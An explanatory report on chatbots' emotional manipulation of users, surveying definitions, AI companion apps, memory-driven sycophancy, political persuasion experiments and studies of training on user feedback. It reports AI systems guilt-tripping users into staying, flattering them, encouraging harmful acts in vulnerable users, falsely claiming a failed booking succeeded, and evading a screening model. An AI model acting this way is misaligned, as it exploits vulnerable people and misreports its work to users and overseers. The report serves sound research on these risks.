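# Emotional manipulation by chatbots and how little personal information it takes

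## What emotional manipulation means, and what a chatbot can know about its user

A chatbot is a program that converses in natural language. It manipulates a user emotionally when it steers their beliefs, choices or attachments through their feelings and weaknesses, in a way that gets around their own judgement. The subject has been studied more since companies began to offer AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant. Users may confide in them for months. Throughout this work, researchers ask what the chatbot knew about the person and how much that knowledge added to its influence.

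*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an experiment in which American adults chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then said goodbye. One group received the reply "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", which the researchers had drawn from an audit of commercial companion apps. A control group received a polite wish for a peaceful day. On average, the people who got the plea stayed longer. Everyone in that group got the same message, regardless of who they were or what they had told Jessie, so the plea used no personal information.

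### Persuasion, manipulation and emotional manipulation

From here on, persuasion means any attempt to change a belief or a choice, including by open argument. Philosophers often use the word more narrowly to mean rational persuasion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. The paper contrasts this with coercion, which narrows someone's options until only one makes sense. Manipulation differs from both, but there is little agreement on how to define it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers dispute how to tell it from legitimate influence.

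The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an imaginary man, Irving, who wants a woman named Tonya to change her plans. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, feed one of her fears or lead her to doubt her own judgement. Most people would call all of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

Susser and his co-authors answer that manipulation is hidden influence. The target is unaware of it, could not easily become aware of it, and gives way because it exploits a weakness in how they make decisions. Guilt trips are difficult for this view because the target usually knows what is happening. Susser and his co-authors reply that an open guilt trip is probably a failed attempt at a covert one, and that it succeeds as manipulation only when the target doesn't notice the strategy. This reply doesn't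 fit Jessie's plea well, because the purpose of "Please don't leave" is obvious to anyone who reads it. A defender could say that the commercial motive is hidden, since the plea doesn't mention that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, all of which benefit from longer use. But a user who fully understands the business model may still feel pressure to stay. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that the criterion misses some important forms of manipulation and can also include too much. If the hidden element were the involvement of AI, any influence from undeclared AI text would count as manipulative.

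Other accounts define manipulation in terms of weakness. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that to manipulate someone is to deceive them or to play on a supposed weakness of theirs. This definition covers the plea more easily, because a person who dreads letting others down is vulnerable to it in a way that a more detached person is not, whether or not either of them sees through it. It also explains why personal information might matter, since anyone who knows a person's weakness can exploit it. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the definition joins two conditions with an "or" without explaining why trickery and pressure should be the same kind of thing.

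The third idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages and hypnosis as popularly imagined, but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya keeps deliberating throughout. A looser version that counts any non-rational influence would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for a job interview. Massimo Renzo revises the idea by suggesting that the manipulator turns the target's reasoning against them, so that they respond badly to the reasons they actually have. On that reading, the plea supplies a consideration that would normally deserve weight (someone will be hurt if you go) when it is far from clear that anyone will be hurt.

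Some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. Experimenters have tended to proceed without such a definition. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) look for concealment, exploitation of vulnerabilities and tailoring to the individual, but do not require all three in every case.

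This report similarly defines emotional manipulation as influence that works on a person's feelings or weaknesses in a way that bypasses or undermines their own judgement. Manipulation is often concealed, but it doesn't have to be. Emotion alone is not enough either, so a chatbot does not manipulate a grieving user just by consoling them. The report treats hidden aims separately. A hidden aim is a goal that someone has given the chatbot without telling the user, and that may conflict with the user's interest. Legal definitions differ again, and are covered later with the protective measures. The definition is hard to apply in practice because researchers can measure whether a rating changed or a conversation continued, but can rarely observe judgement being undermined. Showing that a chatbot manipulated people, and did not only influence them, therefore usually requires an argument as well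 as a measurement.

The definition also does not require the chatbot to have intended anything. If a company lets software test many messages and keep whichever ones hold users longest, the software may settle on guilt trips that nobody chose. One could say this is not manipulation because there is no manipulator, call it manipulation in a looser sense, or blame the designers for taking too little care over how their system would influence people. Which view one takes makes little difference to the person reading the message, and the experiments measure the effects on that person.

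### Companions, memory and personalisation

A companion app typically gives the user a character with a name and a picture that answers typed or spoken messages within seconds, at any hour. Replika offers each user a single companion, while Character.ai offers millions of characters made by other users. According to Bengio and colleagues, some companions have tens of millions of active users, and in one survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. Some continued because they were lonely. People also become attached by accident to general-purpose assistants that they first opened for work.

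The language model behind such an app does not by itself remember anyone. It produces each reply from the text that the app supplies at that moment. During a conversation, the app supplies as much of the exchange so far as fits, so the companion can refer back to something from ten minutes ago. Once the conversation closes, that text is no longer available to the model unless the app has saved it. An app's memory feature saves transcripts, or short notes such as "sister died in March", and supplies them to later conversations. Auditors have to prevent this saved material from affecting their tests. When De Freitas and colleagues tested Replika, they created a new profile for every conversation so that earlier chats could not affect the replies. A user's emotional history is what they have disclosed over time about fears, losses, moods and relationships, in a form the system can retrieve.

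Personalisation is the use of such information to adapt what the chatbot says. An app can store a lot of information and use little of it, so having a memory does not show that any particular reply was personalised. In most experiments, the information comes instead from a profile, a set of facts that the researchers give the chatbot before it responds. Shen and colleagues, for instance, built their profiles from a questionnaire on demographics, values and personality. They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that has a harmful aim and presents itself to a lonely user as the only place to turn, giving the user's introversion as the reason. A chatbot could equally have used the same fact to give good advice about meeting people.

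### Five levels of personal information

Studies differ widely in what they let the system know. It helps to sort them into five levels:

1. Nothing beyond the present conversation.
2. A few demographic facts, such as age and sex, or an opinion the user has stated.
3. A personality score, usually from a questionnaire.
4. A stored history of what the user has said across many conversations.
5. Live bodily signals, such as heart rate from a watch or facial expression from a camera.

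This report orders the levels roughly from what any stranger could learn to what only long acquaintance or a sensor could supply. The order is for convenience and is not an established scale. It does not rank the levels by influence, which has to be determined from the evidence. The levels also overlap. A stored history will normally contain the user's age, and one sentence about a divorce in the current conversation may reveal more than any personality score.

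A chatbot with no profile of its user still learns from what the user types, which affects how to read many experiments. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, observe that a conversational agent, unlike a fixed post, can change its arguments from turn to turn in response to what the user reveals. In the experiment by Shen and her co-authors, participants picked a question to bring to the chatbot, and one option was a statement that the user feels lonely and has no one to talk to. A participant who chose it had disclosed the most useful fact available before it mattered whether the chatbot was "personalised" or "generic". Comparing the two conditions measures what the extra facts added, and a finding that they added nothing would not show that the generic chatbot had no information about its user. The comparison is cleaner when people read a fixed message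 and type nothing.

Ordinary text can also reveal mood. Susser and colleagues recount a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents. According to the documents, the company could detect from posts, pictures and online activity when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements.

### How studies express the size of an effect

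A hypothetical trial illustrates the four measures that recur in this literature. Two hundred people talk to a chatbot about a paid wellbeing app. The chatbot promotes the app to half of them and stays neutral with the rest. Before and after the conversation, everyone rates from 0 to 100 how much they agree that the app is worth its price. At the end, they can choose to buy it.

| | Neutral chatbot | Promoting chatbot |
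|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Average agreement before | 40 | 40 |
| Average agreement after | 42 | 50 |
| Number who bought the app | 20 | 30 |

The percentage-point shift is the change in average agreement compared with the control group. Agreement rose by 10 points with the promoting chatbot and by 2 with the neutral one, so the shift is 8 points. Because this is an average, it might mean that everybody's agreement changed slightly or that a few people's changed a lot.

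A standardised effect size lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. The usual version, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores typically vary around the average. If the final ratings have a standard deviation of 20, a difference of 8 gives a d of 8/20, or 0.4. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

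The odds ratio suits yes-or-no outcomes. With the promoting chatbot, 30 people bought and 70 did not, so the odds of buying were 30/70, or about 0.43. With the neutral chatbot, they were 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.43 divided by 0.25, or about 1.7, where 1 would mean no difference. Purchases rose from 20 per cent to 30 per cent, so people were 50 per cent more likely to buy with the promoting chatbot, not 70 per cent, as the odds ratio is easily misread to mean.

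A confidence interval shows how precise a study's estimate is. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the shift in agreement runs from about 2.5 to 13.5 points, so some effect on opinion is likely, though its size is uncertain. The interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.9 to 3.3. This range includes 1, which would mean no effect, so it is unclear whether the promotion sold anything.

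### Four outcomes that studies often blur

The invented trial showed a fairly clear effect on a rating but only a doubtful one on a purchase, and real studies can have similarly mixed results. A changed belief is a difference in what people say they think, which researchers generally record on a scale like the one above. When Shen and her co-authors tested whether automated manipulation detectors could predict belief change, they measured the size of each person's shift but not its direction, so a participant who moved ten points away from the chatbot's view counted the same as one who moved ten points towards it.

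A changed choice is a difference in what people do, such as which option they pick or whether they donate or buy. Choices involving real money deserve more weight than hypothetical ones. Changed opinions and changed choices can look alike because both may be reported in percentage points. A table in the *International AI Safety Report* lists a 12-point effect on policy issues in the same column as a 40-point rise in error rate from a sabotage test on 108 people. Those two figures shouldn't be ranked by size, because one measures opinions and the other measures mistakes.

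Longer use means more time or more messages. De Freitas and colleagues counted the seconds, messages and words that followed the user's goodbye, for up to ten minutes. These are firm measurements of behaviour, but they don't show why the person stayed. Someone who stays another minute to tell the chatbot off raises all three counts.

Dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other support. It is the most serious of the four outcomes and the slowest to appear. Hours of use are a poor measure of it, since one person may spend whole evenings on a companion app for fun and drop it without regret, while another needs ten minutes every night in order to sleep. Beliefs are no better a measure. One hidden aim that Shen and colleagues gave their chatbot was to increase dependency and engagement, and one of the statements they used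 to measure its effect was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. A participant could come to agree with that statement much more strongly and still never use a companion app again.

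## How an emotional history could be exploited: theory and simulated users

A stored emotional history could contribute to any of these outcomes through much the same process. Ruth, an invented user, is 61 and talks to a companion app most evenings. One night in March she writes that her brother has died and that she had been ignoring his calls. The app saves a note of this, and from that note and others it infers that Ruth dreads letting people down. When she starts to cancel her subscription in May, the companion replies that it will feel abandoned, and she keeps paying. If the company's software counts this as a success, similar replies become more likely for Ruth and other users.

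The sequence has six steps. Ruth discloses something painful, and the system stores it, infers a fear or need, picks a moment, responds in a way that exploits it, and is rewarded if she stays or complies. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately.

Disclosure and attachment often occur together. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users expressed dependence on a chatbot after telling it about their problems and receiving support. A chatbot can then store what users disclose without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 users of ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion. The system had created 96 per cent of the entries unilaterally, and 52 per cent contained psychological insights about the user.

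A chatbot can infer more about a user than its memory feature saves. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager to request sick leave. A memory feature would save only the request, but a language model can plausibly use general knowledge of workplaces and illness to infer Alice's role, her relationship with her manager and something about her health. Earlier studies had shown that models could infer sensitive attributes from a person's text and pictures, and personality traits from free conversation with a chatbot.

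These inferences are often wrong. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks, then judge how well two models had inferred their political views from those conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71 per cent of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent. Political views are probably easier to infer than the reasons for someone's grief. Ruth may have ignored her brother's calls because he had treated her badly, in which case an appeal to guilt would not work.

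Picking the moment can require no personal information. A goodbye was enough for the apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited. The answer can be a claim like the one recalled by users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), whose companions said they were the only one who truly understood them. The reward can come from automated training, or from a manager who looks at the figures and keeps a feature.

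### What each level of information would add

Suppose the aim is always to stop Ruth from cancelling. A chatbot with access only to the current conversation has her message saying that she wants to leave. It can make the kind of plea that Jessie made to everyone, then adjust to her replies. If she explains that she wants to spend her evenings with her daughter instead, she has given it quite personal information in one message.

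Ruth's age and sex support only guesses based on averages. A woman of 61 is more likely than a woman of 30 to have lost a brother, but most replies that assumed a bereavement would confuse the reader. An opinion she has stated is more useful. If she has complained about the price, the system can answer that objection.

A personality score could help the system choose between kinds of appeal. High agreeableness, for instance, might suggest that Ruth finds it hard to refuse people and that guilt would move her more than flattery, but the system couldn't learn from the score what she feels guilty about.

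The stored history supplies that. The system can now draw a parallel between the companion waiting to hear from Ruth and the brother who was waiting too. It also has a record of Ruth's own behavior, including which nights she writes and which replies kept her talking, whereas a personality score only groups her with people who gave similar answers to a questionnaire. But the history can go out of date, since she may have made her peace with what happened by November.

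A live pulse reading from Ruth's watch would show within seconds whether a message had agitated or calmed her, before she typed anything. That would help a chatbot time its messages and decide whether to press on. It would be a poor guide to the cause, because her pulse also rises when she climbs the stairs.

Each level allows a more specific appeal, but a more specific appeal won't necessarily work better. A plea that mentioned Ruth's brother might disgust her so much that she closed the account, when a bland one would have kept her for another month.

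### Design, side effect and misuse

Ruth's companion could behave this way because the company designed it to, because training on engagement or approval produced the behaviour as a side effect, or because a third party misused the system or its data. The cause affects who is to blame and which remedies would work. A ban on deliberate manipulation, for example, may do little about behaviour that nobody intended.

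The argument that companies will exploit emotional histories deliberately is that they earn money from longer use. A company can count subscriptions and minutes exactly but has no comparable measure of whether its users are better off, and a history like Ruth's helps it predict what will keep her using the app. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper about teenagers, argues that subscriptions, memory limits and corporate control can turn emotional attachment into economic dependence. If Ruth cannot take her companion's memories to a rival app, leaving means losing the only listener that already has her whole story.

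Advertisers would be a second group of paying customers for chatbot companies. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced personalised advertisements based on the context of conversations. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, argues that a conversational agent can, like a good salesperson, earn a customer's trust, find out their reservations and work on them. His argument is a forecast about augmented reality, which merges virtual objects into a person's experience of the real world. Companies may have a commercial motive to manipulate users, but that doesn't establish how they behave. They also have reasons for restraint, since customers who feel used may cancel and tell others why.

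Another argument is that the system has more information about Ruth than she has about it. She sees only its reply, while the system has her history, whatever it has inferred from that history, and possibly the results of trying similar replies on many other people. She cannot compare the reply with others it might have sent. A human friend may know her weak points just as well, but she knows some of his, and he would risk losing the friendship. Some platforms let users read and delete stored memories, which reduces the inequality but does not remove it, because a list of saved facts does not include the conclusions a model can draw from them.

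Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew such inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories and showed them the results. The 18 participants reviewed 215 inferences in total. They were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. They generally accepted the provider making and using inferences, but were much less willing to let advertisers or outside apps have them. This suggests that people object more to inferences being shared with third parties than to a chatbot making them. However, the sample was small, and participants judged only inferences that they could see.

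The same memory could also help Ruth. A companion with the note about her brother can notice that she is blaming herself again, or suggest that she ring her daughter on the anniversary. Without the note, she has to explain the death every time. Therapists and close friends also know where a person is vulnerable, and few people would want them to forget. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites a two-month study which found that companion robots engaged children more when they had persistent memory. The paper also warns that loneliness makes people easier to manipulate, and that the promise to relieve it could become part of a "dark pattern", a design that steers people against their own interests. Both sides can accept that memory is useful, but they differ over whether the company's measure of success rewards suggesting that Ruth ring her daughter, which may shorten the conversation.

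A third party could misuse an emotional history without the company's cooperation. A scammer who obtained Ruth's notes could write a convincing letter from the unanswered calls alone, without using the chatbot. Other schemes would exploit the user's attachment to the chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a companion app where some users became romantically attached to a chatbot that was sometimes used to sell services or collect personal data. A seller could be the company or an outsider, and the user would have trouble telling which. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a hypothetical scheme in which criminals copy someone's companion and threaten to torture the copy unless they are paid. This is speculation, and the authors point to a work of fiction that explores the same idea.

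### Training on users' approval

The side effect is the easiest of the three to test without human subjects, because researchers can train a model and see what it learns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The model held short conversations with simulated users, and another language model generated the users' reactions, equivalent to a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

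In one setting, which resembled therapy, the simulated users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it. The model discouraged them at first, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged them. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

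Not everyone would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers made the vulnerable users a minority, in some runs only 2 per cent. Each user came with a short background description, which implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent and made their own decisions. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not state that anyone was gullible, so it could evidently identify the vulnerable users from other cues.

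In this experiment, a few lines about a person's character were enough for the model to target particular users. Without that information, manipulation would presumably have lost the model more approval from the 98 per cent than it gained from the rest. Williams and colleagues contrast users with the paid raters whom companies often use in training. The model usually has no information about those raters, so it can only learn tactics that work on people in general. With users, the conversation or a memory feature gives the model information about the person who will judge the reply.

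The remedies worked poorly. Mixing standard safety examples into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which might have falsely reassured a developer. The researchers also used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which the screening model was bad at recognising as harmful.

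Public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the problem, because they don't test how a model treats vulnerable users. Models trained on the approval of vulnerable users often scored much the same as before, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores.

The experiment has large gaps as evidence about real companions. The researchers decided in advance how vulnerable people would rate the replies, so the results show what training does if such people exist, but not how many there are. The models are now old and were small at the time, though Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed the same behaviour. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, it became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect better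 training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their results do not cover months of evening use like Ruth's.

It is less clear whether real raters reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded tens of thousands of responses from three collections of human ratings. In each collection, people more often preferred the more agreeable response, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result. Much of this preference also appeared where agreement was appropriate, as when the user was right. On false or unfounded claims about morals and relationships, raters in one collection favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly disfavoured it. These results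 weaken the idea that people always train chatbots to flatter them, but this could still happen on the personal topics that companion chatbots deal with, depending on who does the rating.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested a way that models could learn to agree too readily without any influence from users. Companies often have one language model grade another's replies against written criteria. The researchers asked a model for criteria that would reward values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The supportiveness criteria rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony criteria favoured avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. A small model trained on 20 such sets of criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for criteria that favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and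 the researchers had picked those 20 values because they expected them to produce it. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, a company that asks for a supportive companion in good faith could get one that agrees slightly too readily.

### Whether memory makes a chatbot more agreeable

Suppose Ruth writes, after a bad phone call, that her daughter has never cared about her. A good friend might ask what happened. If the chatbot just agrees, Ruth may feel better for a while, but the chatbot becomes more important to her and her daughter less so. Agreeing too readily is not always manipulation, but it comes close to it when it gives a lonely person a reason to withdraw from other people. Several recent studies have examined whether information about the user makes chatbots more likely to agree too readily.

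Jain and colleagues found that most of the models they tested became more agreeable when given material from a user's past conversations. They collected two weeks of conversations from 38 students and had five models answer requests for personal advice with and without that material. A short memory profile was associated with the largest rises in agreement for three of the models: 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when given the students' conversations, but also when given invented conversations unrelated to them, so part of the effect may come from the presence of a long conversation, whatever its content.

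Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these explanations more carefully. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement from particular invented people, and gave each message to 14 models. When a one-paragraph profile of the right person came directly before the message, the share of replies that agreed inappropriately rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. This figure does not measure a change in anyone's opinion. A profile of the wrong person changed little, so the fit between profile and message mattered. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

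Even without a profile, the models responded to cues in the message itself. They agreed inappropriately 34.2 per cent of the time when a message signalled that its writer was not open to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent when the writer seemed open to it. That gap of 20 points is nearly three times the average effect of the profile.

More material did not produce more agreement either. A profile's effect fell by almost half after 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions, about the length of a short book. A long personal conversation with no profile increased agreement by only about two points, and agreement rose even when the conversation was someone else's. Jain and colleagues also found that for three of their five models, a short summary of a user had more effect than the full record.

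Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Recalling Too Well*. They wrote conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morals, then tested whether models that had originally answered a question correctly would switch to the answer the user's mistake implied. With the full conversation available, GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7 per cent of the moral questions. When Mem0, a commercial memory product, condensed the conversation first, the figure rose to 41.2 per cent. Mem0 had supplied an average of 1.3 memories per question, about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. The researchers think the condensing step keeps what the user believed and discards the assistant's objections. When the user had admitted the mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 fell to 6.9 per cent across the models tested.

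For Ruth, this could mean a note that her daughter doesn't care about her, with no record of the later conversation in which she partly took it back. The effect on science questions was far smaller, and GPT-5.2 never exceeded 4 per cent with any of the three memory products tested. The researchers work for Writer, an AI company, and propose their own fixes, which include also saving the assistant's side of the conversation. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds another failure to look for, in which a chatbot confirms a memory it doesn't have because the user suggested it.

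Bensal and colleagues' results also provide evidence in favour of memory, because stored beliefs could correct a model as well as mislead it. When the researchers stored correct beliefs instead of mistaken ones, models that had been wrong changed to the right answer on 72 to 87 per cent of the moral questions.

The chatbot's role may matter too. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented descriptions of users, including age, employment and personality traits. The models generally became more emotionally validating. When answering open-ended requests for advice, they also became more willing to question how the user had framed the problem. In debates, where the model acted more like a peer, they became more open to the user's position. One model was tested in ten-round arguments,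 and it gave up its position significantly more often when its opponent appealed to detailed personal experience. A companion presents itself as a friend, which is closer to the peer role, but users also ask it for advice, so these results do not establish how it would behave. Like the other studies of memory, this one measured what models wrote, not how the replies affected people.

### Simulated people and opinion change

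Simulating the person as well as the chatbot seems to offer a way round that limit. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, ran 50,000 group discussions about 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played the human participants, who rated each statement on a five-point scale, heard from one another over seven rounds and remembered their last four encounters. In most runs they also consulted a chatbot. The researchers gave it no information about the person, the person's previous answer (a thin profile), or a description of characteristics such as religion (a richer one), and told it to agree, disagree or stay neutral.

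The richer description increased the chatbot's influence only when the chatbot took a side. In mixed groups, when the chatbot disagreed with a person it knew nothing about, final ratings differed by 0.123 of a point from those in discussions with no chatbot. The difference was 0.211 when the chatbot had the description, but 0.098 when it had the person's previous answer, which was smaller than with no information. When the chatbot stayed neutral, neither kind of information significantly changed its influence.

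These effects are small. The description added about 0.09 of a point on the five-point scale, or roughly two points on a scale from 0 to 100. Grisold and Schneider also measured the size of each difference but not its direction, so random variation can add to the totals but cannot cancel out. Even the richer profile contained nothing like the emotional history that Ruth's app has stored, so it belongs with the demographic facts.

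The larger problem is that the people are simulated. A language model playing a religious man of 60 is given little beyond that description, so a chatbot with the same description has almost all the information there is about him. A real man has decades of experience that the profile leaves out, and may resent being addressed as a type. The simulation therefore tests personal information under the most favorable conditions. It also relies on what the models have learned about how people respond to arguments, which is what it is supposed to test. The three models that Grisold and Schneider used agreed closely on which conditions had the most influence, but only weakly on individual statements, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.4. At least some of the models must therefore be poor at predicting which topics influence real people.

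Grisold and Schneider accept that simulated participants can flatten social identities and respond differently from humans, and they present their findings as hypotheses to test on people. The gap between simulated and human responses is wider for emotional manipulation than for opinions. A model can write that it feels guilty about leaving, but it has no family or free time to fill, and it will not miss the companion after the simulation ends.

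## Debate and political experiments: demographic facts and stated opinions

Experiments on real people have mostly been about politics. A chatbot argues for a position, and researchers usually measure whether participants agree with it more afterwards. This is open persuasion, not emotional manipulation, but the experiments are still useful here because researchers can give the chatbot facts about some participants, withhold them for others and compare the results. Outsiders can rarely do that with a commercial companion app. The facts are mostly demographic details and opinions that participants have stated themselves.

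Political campaigns tailored messages to individuals and small groups long before language models existed, a practice called microtargeting. It was expensive because people had to build the profiles and write each version. A language model can write a new version for every voter at very little cost. How much a campaign gains from this depends on how differently people respond to the same argument. If the best case for a policy persuades a retired farmer and a student about equally well, it helps little to know which of them will read it. Researchers disagree about how large these differences are.

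In an early test published in 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts put people's demographic and political details into GPT-4's instructions and had it argue about political issues. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recount in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) that GPT-4 was broadly persuasive in this test, but that tailoring made no significant difference. Other early results were more favourable to tailoring, including those of *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, in which ChatGPT matched messages to traits such as personality.

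### GPT-4 against human debaters

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people in the United States for short, live online debates. Each participant debated one question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and argued a randomly assigned side regardless of what they believed. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion.

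The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to debate either a person or GPT-4, and randomly decided whether that opponent received six facts from a survey the participant had filled in: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They instructed GPT-4 to use the facts to find arguments more likely to persuade that participant. The 30 debate questions fell into three groups according to how strongly people tended to feel about them. The weakest group included whether to keep the penny in circulation, and the strongest included whether colleges should consider race in admissions. The combinations of opponent, access to the facts and question group made 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

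Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers subtracted the ratings of people who had argued in favour from 6, so that a higher score always meant a view closer to the opponent's. They estimated the odds that a participant would finish above any given point on the scale. The baseline was a debate against another person who did not have the six facts.

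| Opponent | Odds of higher agreement, compared with the baseline | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with the six facts | 15.7 per cent lower | 42.2 per cent lower to 23.0 per cent higher |
| GPT-4 without the facts | 21.9 per cent higher | 16.2 per cent lower to 77.3 per cent higher |
| GPT-4 with the six facts | 81.2 per cent higher | 26.0 to 160.7 per cent higher |

Only GPT-4 with the six facts clearly outperformed the human baseline. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

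A rise of 81.2 per cent in the odds is an odds ratio of 1.812. Salvi and colleagues also express the result by saying that GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time, leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive. To see how the two figures are related, choose a point on the agreement scale. Let p be the probability that someone who debated GPT-4 with the facts finishes above that point, and q the same probability for someone who debated a human. Now pick one person at random from each group. The chance that only the GPT-4 debater is above the point is p(1 − q), and the chance that only the human's debater is above it is q(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

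p(1 − q) / q(1 − p) = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)] = 1.812,

which is the odds ratio. So for every 1.812 pairs in which only the GPT-4 debater is above the point, there is one pair in which only the human's debater is. GPT-4's share of these pairs is 1.812 / (1.812 + 1), or 64.4 per cent. The same calculation turns the interval for the odds into a range from 56 to 72 per cent. The conversion is exact for a single point on the scale and approximate for all five ratings together.

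The 64.4 per cent figure is clearly above the 50 per cent expected from an even contest, but well below 100 per cent. It is not the proportion of people whom GPT-4 persuaded. If 30 in 100 people finished above some point on the scale after debating a human, an odds ratio of 1.812 means that about 44 in 100 would do so after debating GPT-4 when it had demographic facts about them.

### What the six facts added

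The figure of 81.2 per cent combines two changes, because the baseline opponent was a human and had no facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts shows what the facts contributed. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in an *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, but the interval runs from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher, and the corrected P value is 0.07.

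The best estimate is therefore still that the six facts helped, perhaps considerably, but the experiment can't rule out that they made no difference. The researchers attribute this uncertainty to small samples, since only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. They now advise caution about crediting the result to personalisation, because it may partly reflect GPT-4's general skill in argument.

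The 81.2 per cent is an increase in odds relative to human debaters, but it is easy to mistake for the effect of the profile. In its sample-size calculation, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes the figure as an increase in the probability of persuasion with personalisation. The paper's introduction mentions the human comparison but calls the 64.4 per cent a success rate.

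The error could lead researchers to run experiments on profiles with too few participants. Dalmiere and colleagues converted the odds ratio of 1.812 into a Cohen's d of 0.33, but the corrected odds ratio for the profile, 1.487, converts to about 0.22. Detecting the smaller effect takes more than twice as many people, so a researcher who relied on the larger figure could easily miss a real effect and conclude that profiles are useless.

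Dalmiere and colleagues studied how training affects persuasion. Their 835 participants read texts on ten political questions, and every text from a language model was tailored to the reader's profile. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The experiment didn't include untailored texts from the language models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the profile, but it does show that having a profile doesn't guarantee influence.

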